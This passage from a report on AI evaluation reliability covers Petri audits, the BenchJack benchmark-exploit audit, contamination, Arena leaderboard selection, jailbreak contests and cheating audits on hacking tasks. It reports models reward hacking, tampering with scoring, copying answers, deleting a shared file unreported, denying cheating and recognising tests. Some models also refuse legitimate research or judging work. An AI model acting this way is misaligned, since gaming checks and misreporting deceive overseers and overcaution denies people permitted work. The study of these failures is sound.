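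They had chosen AgentDojo deliberately, but they also drew a random sample of ten evaluations. Three of the ten could be analysed, and in all three the winner depended on the scoring rule, even among the rules they considered acceptable. On TheAgentCompany, a set of 34 office tasks, a run of Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a run of Claude Sonnet 4 by 36% to 22% when unfinished tasks could earn partial credit, but Sonnet won by five tasks to four when only finished tasks counted. Three cases are too few to show how common this is.

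Another of the three compared GPT-4o's score on the Inspect port of the BBEH reasoning benchmark with the score in the original paper. The port scored 0.7 points lower with an ordinary average, but 1.9 points higher with the harmonic mean that the benchmark prescribes, which gives the most weight to the weakest tasks. Both differences are within five points, so a port can pass that check even when the type of average determines whether it scores above or below the original.

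### Petri and the people who reused it

Petri, a tool that Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, generates its tasks during the test, whereas most benchmarks have fixed tasks. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and their results, and talks to the model under test, going back to an earlier point if the conversation is unproductive. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript on scales such as deception and flattery. In one series of tests, models working for fictional companies sometimes tried to report their employer even when the practice it kept secret was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

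Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seeds on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Some people are likely to be suspicious of a test that ranks its developer's model first, but Anthropic has since taken two steps that may reduce that suspicion. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used auditors from two companies and judges from three, and found Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 about equally good. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

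The UK institute made the most substantial changes to Petri. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. They found that the standard version often looked like a test because it had suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They rebuilt it to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new version less like a test 74% of the time. Anthropic, which had developed and published Petri, drew on this outside work when it made Petri 2.0 more realistic, using the institute's distinction between suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings.

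The institute tested four models and found no sabotage. The automatic judge had flagged some transcripts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Two Claude models often refused to help with the research. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught, and the models could still tell the sabotage tests from real work when asked. The result is therefore reassuring about how these models behaved in the tests, but much less so about how they would behave elsewhere.

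Other groups could also choose which parts of Petri to trust. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept 101 of Petri's 173 seeds and eight of its 38 scales, because the rest measured things like humour or did not separate the models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) checked the scales against models with their safeguards removed. The scale for concerning behaviour distinguished these models from the safe versions almost perfectly, while some other scales failed the checks. The paper also notes that, according to Petri's developers, the scores are useful for comparing models but their absolute values are unstable.

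*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) showed how unstable audit scores can be. The researchers audited the same models with different auditors and gave some auditors extra material. These are the average scores for reward hacking by Grok 4.5, on a scale from 1 to 10, with 20 audits in each cell.

| Material given to the auditor | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
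|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real program's source code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Grok's transcripts from a related benchmark | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The same model is almost never judged to misbehave in one cell and almost always in another. Most of the increase in the last row came from a summary of the benchmark that accompanied the transcripts and probably gave the auditor ideas for traps. When Slater and colleagues described reward hacking differently, the transcripts no longer had this effect. The judges agreed only moderately with one another. A developer that wanted a good score could find settings that produce one, so a Petri score means little unless its publisher also names the auditor and judges and releases everything they received.

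Even careful users can overstate their precision. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports a paired comparison of several training methods on 1,500 Petri scenarios, 100 for each of 15 types of bad behaviour. Scores within a type tend to rise and fall together, so the simple formula, which assumes 1,500 independent pairs, makes the standard error too small. With a correction, the researchers claimed that their method beat discarding half the training data at random, but not that it beat leaving the data unchanged.

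Petri's code is free, but the models it uses often aren't, which also limits openness in practice. Slater and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as judge because it refused to judge too many transcripts, and they dropped some results because GPT-5.6 Sol would not act as auditor.

### What outsiders can check in a developer's own results

Developers run many evaluations privately and publish only the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with basic settings such as temperature and prompt wording. At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of the records. Where developers and outside groups both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside groups' records included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' records included 0.0%. The figures come from structured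 records, which may miss settings that a developer mentions only in the text of a report.

According to Reuel and colleagues, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, so readers seldom have a second result to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Readers can't tell from these differences which organisation was right, and they can't find out what caused the differences without the evaluation settings.

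| Question | Score only | Score and evaluation code | Score, code and full logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks measure what the developer says? | No way to check | Anyone can read them | Anyone can read them |
| Does the scorer make mistakes? | No way to check | Testers can look for them | Testers can also see which answers it marked wrongly |
| How does the model do today? | Outsiders need a test of their own | Anyone with access to the model can run the test | Anyone with access to the model can run the test |
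| Did the model get the reported score? | The developer's word | The developer's word, unless a new run comes close | Anyone can recalculate it |
| Would another scoring rule change the ranking? | No way to check | Only by testing every model again | Anyone can recalculate it |

Developers have some good reasons to hold this material back. Public questions can end up in training data, and the logs of a hacking test may contain working attacks. A developer could still publish its settings, its scoring rule and a list of which tasks each model passed, identified by number. Readers could then calculate a paired standard error or try a rule that counts tasks differently, without seeing the questions.

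Even full logs come from the developer, and nothing in an ordinary log proves that it is complete and unedited. An outsider with access to the same model can rerun a sample of the tasks and look for large discrepancies, but not after the developer withdraws the model.

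## The BenchJack audit of ten public benchmarks

Rerunning a benchmark can expose a misreported score but not a fault in the benchmark itself, because the new run has the same fault. In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released BenchJack, a tool that uses an AI agent to search for ways of scoring well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that it found a way on all ten public benchmarks they tested. Anyone else could have searched the benchmarks' code, including a developer who wanted a better score.

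### Contamination and reward hacking

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without dishonesty, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text and code from the web, including pages that contain public benchmarks. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, is especially exposed because it uses real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and the projects' fixes are public too. A model that has memorized a fix can repeat it without solving the problem.

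OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for this kind of memory. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

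Reward hacking happens during the test. A model may find the answer in a file that the test's makers forgot to remove, or interfere with the program that scores its work. Some models do this without being told to. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. R&D World reports that the rate reached 100% on some RE-Bench tasks where the model could see how its work would be scored.

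Cheating of this kind can also inflate published results. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from material supplied with the tasks. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, or more if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying.

### How the audit worked

BenchJack gives a coding agent the benchmark's source code and takes it through three stages. The Berkeley team used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent.

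1. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and marks its tasks, and notes each point where something the tested model controls reaches the marking program.
2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, which the researchers had derived from past incidents, and records where each flaw is and which tasks it affects.
3. It writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark's official program and refines it to cover as many tasks as possible.

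The attack may use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a real test. This design makes it easy to verify the agent's claim that a flaw matters, by checking whether a program that has solved nothing gets a high score.

The benchmarks covered areas including programming, machine learning, web browsing and desktop computer use. BenchJack found 219 flaws in them. On nine of the ten, it reached a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, on which the attack worked for less than 90% of tasks.

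The table shows how many benchmarks each kind of flaw opened to attack. Four benchmarks count twice because their attacks relied on two kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The model and the marking program share a workspace | 4 |
| The marking program trusts results that the model could have altered | 4 |
| The model can reach the answers | 2 |
| The marking program runs code that the model supplies | 2 |
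| The marking program compares answers with the key too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring rule gives credit without checking the work properly | 1 |
| Text in an answer can sway an AI model that acts as judge | 0 |
| The model has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single flaw that affects every task can help a cheater more than dozens that each affect one task, so the total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how easy these benchmarks were to beat.

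The near-perfect scores show what deliberate cheating could have achieved, but they don't show that the scores companies had published were false. A model being tested is ordinarily trying to do the task and usually can't see the marking code. Zhong and colleagues came closer to those conditions by telling three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks without showing them the marking code. The models succeeded on 323 (16%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, they cheated successfully on 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack did so on nearly all of Terminal-Bench.

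The two studies used different methods, so access to the code may not explain the whole gap. But Zhong and colleagues also tested agents with and without the code on one task from another benchmark, KernelBench. In 49 attempts without the code, no agent found a particular weakness in how the benchmark measured speed. Agents that could read the code exploited it twice. This fits Anderson's assumption that hiding source code makes flaws harder to find for both honest auditors and cheats.

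### Repairing the benchmarks

The Berkeley team then had a second agent repair the flaws, which stopped almost all of the original attacks. But BenchJack found new attacks on the repaired benchmarks, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues blame the original designs. If a model works in the same environment as the program that grades it, patching one route leaves others, and fixing the problem requires rebuilding the benchmark to separate the two.

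The team repeated the audit and repair up to three times on the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no remaining attacks on those two, but a stronger agent might still find one.

A repair can also make a test so strict that it rejects honest work. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a third agent, which had to solve the task properly before they accepted a repair. To save money on KernelBench, they used one known solution for this check instead, and the repairs blocked a legitimate programming technique along with the cheating. Their repairs cut the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench. This is probably because KernelBench uses one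 marking program for every task, so a single repair protects them all, while much of Terminal-Bench's marking is specific to each task.

People had been using these flawed benchmarks to choose models. As with OpenClaw, wide use came before a serious audit, and making the code public didn't help expose the flaws until somebody read it looking for ways to cheat. But the Berkeley researchers needed no one's permission to audit the code, and others could use what they found.

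Some companies that depend on public benchmarks have repaired them too. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used, models could find answers in the tasks' files or on the web. Poolside, which trains coding models, removed the leaked answers from the files and offered its repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers, which also helps its competitors. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) had reported the same leak in SWE-bench. That model's developers switched to SWE-bench's corrected files and applied the same correction to their own training tasks, since a model that can find answers during training learns to look for them.

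A benchmark's makers can also publish their own search for cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 long engineering tasks from the company Mercor. Before accepting a task, the makers had agents try to cheat on it, in some trials with access to the marking code. After testing 14 models, they had AI reviewers read all 2,912 runs and checked by hand each finding that counted. They found attempts to cheat in 38 runs (1.3%). Eight of these runs had earned points, which the makers reduced to zero. They released the run records and audit data, so outsiders can look for cheating that the reviewers missed.

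### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI found a different kind of fault in SWE-bench through a private audit. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. The later audit covered 138 of these that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one.

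OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the problems it audited, or 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the instructions, such as the name of a function, and so rejected working solutions. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass, but the fault OpenAI described made correct solutions fail. The audit also covered only problems that a model had struggled with, leaving out the other 362. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full benchmark.

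Contamination helps a model more when tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the setting the hidden test required. A model that had never seen the software's history would have had to guess the setting.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review, in which a researcher made the final decisions, counted 200 broken tasks. Engineers also reviewed the same suspect tasks, with five engineers per task, and counted 249.

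In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger overhaul by Scale AI and Reflection AI. The companies repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, changing two-thirds of the benchmark. More than half of the repairs dealt with the marking program or its set-up. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution had to solve it from the new text. They accepted the change only if the colleague's solution passed the hidden tests.

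Dan and colleagues also cut off most network access, after a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They now mark each solution in a fresh copy of the task's environment, so changes a model makes outside its submitted work have no effect. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, which leaves little room to rank the best models.

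A company with enough money and staff could thus find faults that people had missed during years of public access. But because the tasks were public, anyone can look up OpenAI's examples and judge whether the tests were unfair, and other companies could repair SWE-Bench Pro. If the tasks had been secret, outsiders would have had to take OpenAI's word about the faults and could not have fixed them.

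### Secret questions

OpenAI nonetheless concluded that developers need more privately written tests. Keeping questions secret prevents contamination while the secret holds, and stops developers from tuning models to them. OWE-Bench gives some idea of how much secrecy can matter. Its agents can test their work on visible cases, but the official score depends on hidden ones. On average, the same work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon the difference was 35 points, and scoring by visible cases would have moved it from eighth place to fifth.

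Part of that difference comes from hidden cases that test new conditions on purpose, rather than from fitting work too closely to the visible cases. Where the makers drew both sets the same way, the average difference was about 11 points.

When a test is secret, outsiders can't see whether it rejects correct answers or measures what its name suggests. OpenAI found faults in 82 SWE-bench Verified problems, even though three experts had approved each one. The owner of a secret test would probably miss similar faults, and nobody else would be able to notice them. Secrecy also doesn't protect against a badly built marking program, which a model can exploit without knowing the questions in advance.

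Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a closed model normally requires sending them to the developer's servers. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek's model by running the open weights itself.

*every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a compromise in which a benchmark has one public set of questions and one private set. The reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI already does this. Outsiders can examine the public questions for faults, and the private ones give a score that is harder to inflate. This works only if the two sets are alike, which outsiders can't verify directly.

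*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate between people, goes further. Its makers publish the method and let anyone recalculate a score from the saved record of a run. If the makers can get access to a model, they also run it on private questions and list the score as verified. The leaderboard labels other results differently because they lack this protection against gaming. One practitioner from each field rated the difficulty of the test's profiles, and together the practitioners agreed with 40 of the makers' 48 ratings.

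Each private question also carries a canary, a rare string that a model should be able to reproduce only if it has trained on the test. Reproducing this canary is weak evidence of a leak, because the makers also print it in their public repository, where a model could have learned it.

The owner of a secret test could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, as Anthropic does with reports of unfixed flaws, and release the questions once the test is retired. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had swapped the questions and look for unfair ones, but only after people had relied on the scores.

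### Unequal access to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena doesn't use a fixed list of questions. Visitors type whatever they like, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had advantages the public couldn't see.

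The most serious problem was private testing. A few companies could enter many unannounced versions of a model, see how each one scored and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, while the score of a company that enters one model has no such bias.

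Companies also learn from the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In one experiment, when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That test uses the same kind of questions as Arena, so the improvement may not extend to other uses.

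Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that Cohere's experience there had prompted the study.

The site's operators rejected the findings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* maintains that any company may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that large laboratories enter more because they develop more. It also points out that when the researchers entered the same model twice, the scores of 1069 and 1054 were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many scores exploits random differences of this size. The operators' better defence, quoted by The Decoder, is that if testing helps models suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Some of the gain from choosing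 among versions is real if the versions differ in quality, but readers still need to know how many versions a company tried.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its policy as updated on 30 April 2026, an unreleased model's score is preliminary. The developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the score if the model isn't public within two weeks or turns out to be different. This deals with part of the fifth condition, that the published version is the one that runs, although Arena relies on the developer's statement unless it discovers a difference. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that its audit still lacked complete records of the versions companies had tested privately. Without them, outsiders can't work out how much of a lead is due to selection.

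Some of the companies Arena ranks are also its customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June. This is a reason to make the records of private tests public, though it doesn't show that Arena favours anyone.

### From capability tests to safety tests

None of the ten benchmarks that BenchJack audited was a safety test. Faults in marking programs are most directly relevant to tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, which are built in much the same way. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent was asked to fix a security flaw. The researchers had deliberately left the project's later history in place, and the agent looked up the official fix before it changed any code. 1Password encountered the same problem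 in its study of AI-written patches.

The danger of such a fault depends on whether it overstates or understates a model's abilities. A model that finds the answer to a hacking task in a stray file looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A test that rejects working attacks, as SWE-bench Verified rejected working repairs, makes a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, and warns that faulty tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

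In tests of behaviour, contamination usually makes a model look safer than it is. A model trained on a published set of harmful requests may refuse those requests but comply with slightly different ones. It may also behave better than usual because it recognises the test. Selecting which results to publish can have the same effect. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena now ranks models on alignment, including whether they do things nobody asked for or falsely report that a task is finished. If a company privately tested many versions there and published only the best result, its model would look more trustworthy partly by luck.

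BenchJack's results are a poorer guide to how easily someone could manipulate these behavioural tests. Many of them have no answer key and rely on an AI judge for marking. BenchJack rated flaws in AI judges among the least severe, but Wang and colleagues list only one of their ten benchmarks, WebArena, as using such a judge. One of the simplest checks they recommend is to run an agent that does nothing, because any task on which it scores above zero must have a faulty scoring rule. This check does not work on a test of harmful behaviour, where an agent that does nothing may deserve full marks for safety. Such a test also has to measure useful work, as AgentDojo does by recording whether an agent under attack completed its user's task.

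## Outside testers compared with developers' own tests

Faulty scoring can mislead outside testers as badly as it can mislead developers testing their own models. Determining which group does better would require giving both the same version of a model, the same time and the same tools, then counting the real problems each found. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but in several cases outsiders have tested a system that its developer had already tested.

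### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used their internal alignment tests to check each other's models for deceptive or harmful behaviour. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

Each company gave the other black-box access to its models, without the weights. OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through the paid public API. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models that would have interrupted the tests, so the testers had slightly more freedom than a customer.

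| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models compared with OpenAI's |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password in the system prompt secret | Equal to o3, with a perfect score |
| Obeying the system prompt when the user contradicts it | Slightly better than o3, and well ahead of the others |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without inventing things | Declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer but invented more |
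| Not scheming against the people in charge | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models and found no serious misalignment in any of them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, adds that o3 did better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures.

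Each company published results in which its rival did better in some respect. This is some evidence of their honesty, although each knew the other was about to publish a report about it.

By OpenAI's account, the exercise mostly confirmed what its own tests had shown. OpenAI said it had already found that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, behaved better than its other models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched the ones it was working on. Anthropic's tests also covered situations that OpenAI's had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing. The lessons OpenAI drew included no serious flaw that was new to it. A company has a reason to say it already knew about its problems, and outsiders can't check this without its earlier internal results.

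The comparison between the two companies' models is also less reliable than it looks in the table. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had attacked particular OpenAI models until they found conversations that worked, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word to Claude. Claude may have scored well only because nobody had looked for its own weak points. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned readers against "sweeping claims" for reasons like these.

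The tests also had limited practical value because they came too late to affect any of the releases. All the models were already public, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

The exercise barely counts as open evaluation, because the models were closed and the companies used their private tests, though Anthropic released its testing tool Petri that October. The testers were outsiders only in that they worked for a competitor. The companies called the exercise a pilot, but the later outside tests they describe come from specialists such as METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR now has access to the company similar to an employee's.

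### Invited and public attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block material such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, then put a later version online in February 2025 for anyone to attack. The main target in both tests was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets an answer to every forbidden question on a list.

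| | Invited test of the prototype | Public challenge, 3 to 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Four people in the public challenge got past all eight questions, but only one of them did it with a universal jailbreak.

The counts are too small to show that the crowd was better than the invited testers at finding universal jailbreaks. If the two groups were equally good, and universal jailbreaks turned up at random once every 3,700 hours on average, a group that worked for 3,000 hours would still have a 44% chance of finding none (e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 0.44).

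They also attacked different systems. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic made the later version less strict, which made it easier to break regardless of who was attacking it.

In Anthropic's automated test of the later version, 4.4% of 10,000 attack prompts got through, but that percentage didn't show whether one persistent person could unlock everything. A week of attempts in the public challenge showed that somebody could. Anthropic learned this without publishing the classifiers, since only entry to the contest was open. The invited testers were also mostly outsiders, so comparing the invited and public tests provides little evidence about the effect of testers' independence.

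### Judging a crowd's reports on OLMo

An earlier contest did use an open model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. In August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in it at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes the event.

Participants in the contest could report any kind of flaw. A panel from OLMo's safety programme read the reports and paid for those that showed a need to change the model's public documentation, which describes the model's purpose, capabilities and risks.

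A one-letter message sent to a server with a false length was enough to prove that Heartbleed was real. One bad answer from a language model proves much less, because the model may answer differently the next time and its documentation may already warn about such answers. A useful report has to establish how often the problem occurs, in what circumstances, and why the documentation would mislead someone about it. Many people who can get a model to give a bad answer can't establish all of this. Someone on the developer's side then has to follow the argument and judge the report, and *To Err is AI* includes the need to staff that work among its lessons.

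Later contests have been far too large for a panel of this kind. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models for prizes. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once.

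No panel could judge 157,308 successes one at a time, so a contest of this size needs a fixed rule for what counts as a break. A fixed rule counts only the kinds of failure its makers anticipated. OLMo's contest could turn up unanticipated failures, but people had to judge them, and expert time is limited. Maintainers of open-source software face the same shortage when they receive AI-generated bug reports.

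The OLMo event doesn't show whether open weights helped anybody find more. There was no matching contest on a closed model.

### Gray Swan's private scenarios and public scores

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that publishes the results of 17 safety benchmarks. Its reward hacking test received the most attention because results differed widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

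Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, told to free up space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

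Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It publishes a description of its methods, a report on each model, and the data behind its charts, which is broken down by model and environment and which anyone may reuse. Outsiders can therefore recalculate averages or check whether one environment produced most of a model's score, but they can't read every scenario to judge whether the behaviour was cheating. Deleting another team's file clearly is, but other cases may be less clear, and only Gray Swan can settle those while the items are private.

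The scores are precise enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to rank models with similar scores. If the five repeats apply to each of the 25 scenarios, each model gets 125 runs, so 0.8% is a single run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

A low cheating score does not mean that a model is safe in other ways. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also covers attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of giving way within 15 different attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

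Gray Swan is independent of the developers in some respects. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter, who presented the tracker to the press, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties do not show that the ranking is biased, and Gray Swan promises to publish every result, which would make favouritism harder. However, an outsider who suspected bias could not rule it out by running the same scenarios.

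On the same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index that used more public material. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, and measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (*Toward a safer future*, 2026).

### What an outside audit found on hacking tasks

The closest comparison between a developer's published score and an outside audit is on Cybench, a public benchmark of hacking tasks. Anthropic called the benchmark "saturated" and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic had not checked the passes for cheating.

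Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated, some by searching the web for published solutions and others by reading the answer from the test's own files.

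The audit's average over 22 models doesn't show how much of one model's near-perfect score was honest, and Anthropic may have restricted its model's access to the web, so the audit's figure can't simply be subtracted from the developer's score. But the audit does show that a pass rate on tasks like these means little until somebody has read the transcripts. The UK government's testers reached a compatible result with closed models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the testers tried cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

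Earlier audits had found little cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST review that found it in 0.3% of Cybench logs, less than a hundredth of Kouremetis's own figure of 37.1%. Part of the gap arises because the review divided by all logs, while Kouremetis divided only by passes. As a share of all logs, Kouremetis's figure would be about 15%, which is still fifty times the review's.

| Test | What the figure counts | Rate of cheating |
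|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs on ordinary tasks in which one model cheated | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis | Passes on hacking tasks that involved cheating, 22 models | 37.1% |
| NIST review | All Cybench logs | 0.3% |
| OWE-Bench | Runs with an attempt to cheat, 14 models | 1.3% |

Cheating rates depend on the test, because some tasks offer more chances to cheat than others and testers disagree about what counts as cheating. A developer could honestly report a rate of 2% from its own tests for a model that scores 20% on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's figures are useful for comparing models given the same Gray Swan test, but a difference between one of those figures and a developer's own would mostly reflect differences between the two tests.

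### Why the results are hard to compare

Small decisions by testers can change results a great deal. When Kouremetis added a strict warning against cheating, the models' cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after a warning. A developer that includes such a warning and an outside tester that omits it can therefore report very different results for the same model on the same tasks.

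An outside tester with little money may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British hacking test in which giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, and they were still improving at the largest amount tested. OpenAI makes the same point about the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. An outsider may lack the developer's knowledge of which harness suits the model.

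Attackers' effort works the same way. In Gray Swan's November contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who made 25 would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, and some people are much better at this than others. But the same safeguards could still have a reported failure rate of 2.8% per attempt or 50% per determined attacker.

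How testers count doubtful runs can halve a result. According to OpenAI, METR tested GPT-5.4 to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Both estimates come from the same outside testers and the same model, so the testers' independence does not explain the difference.

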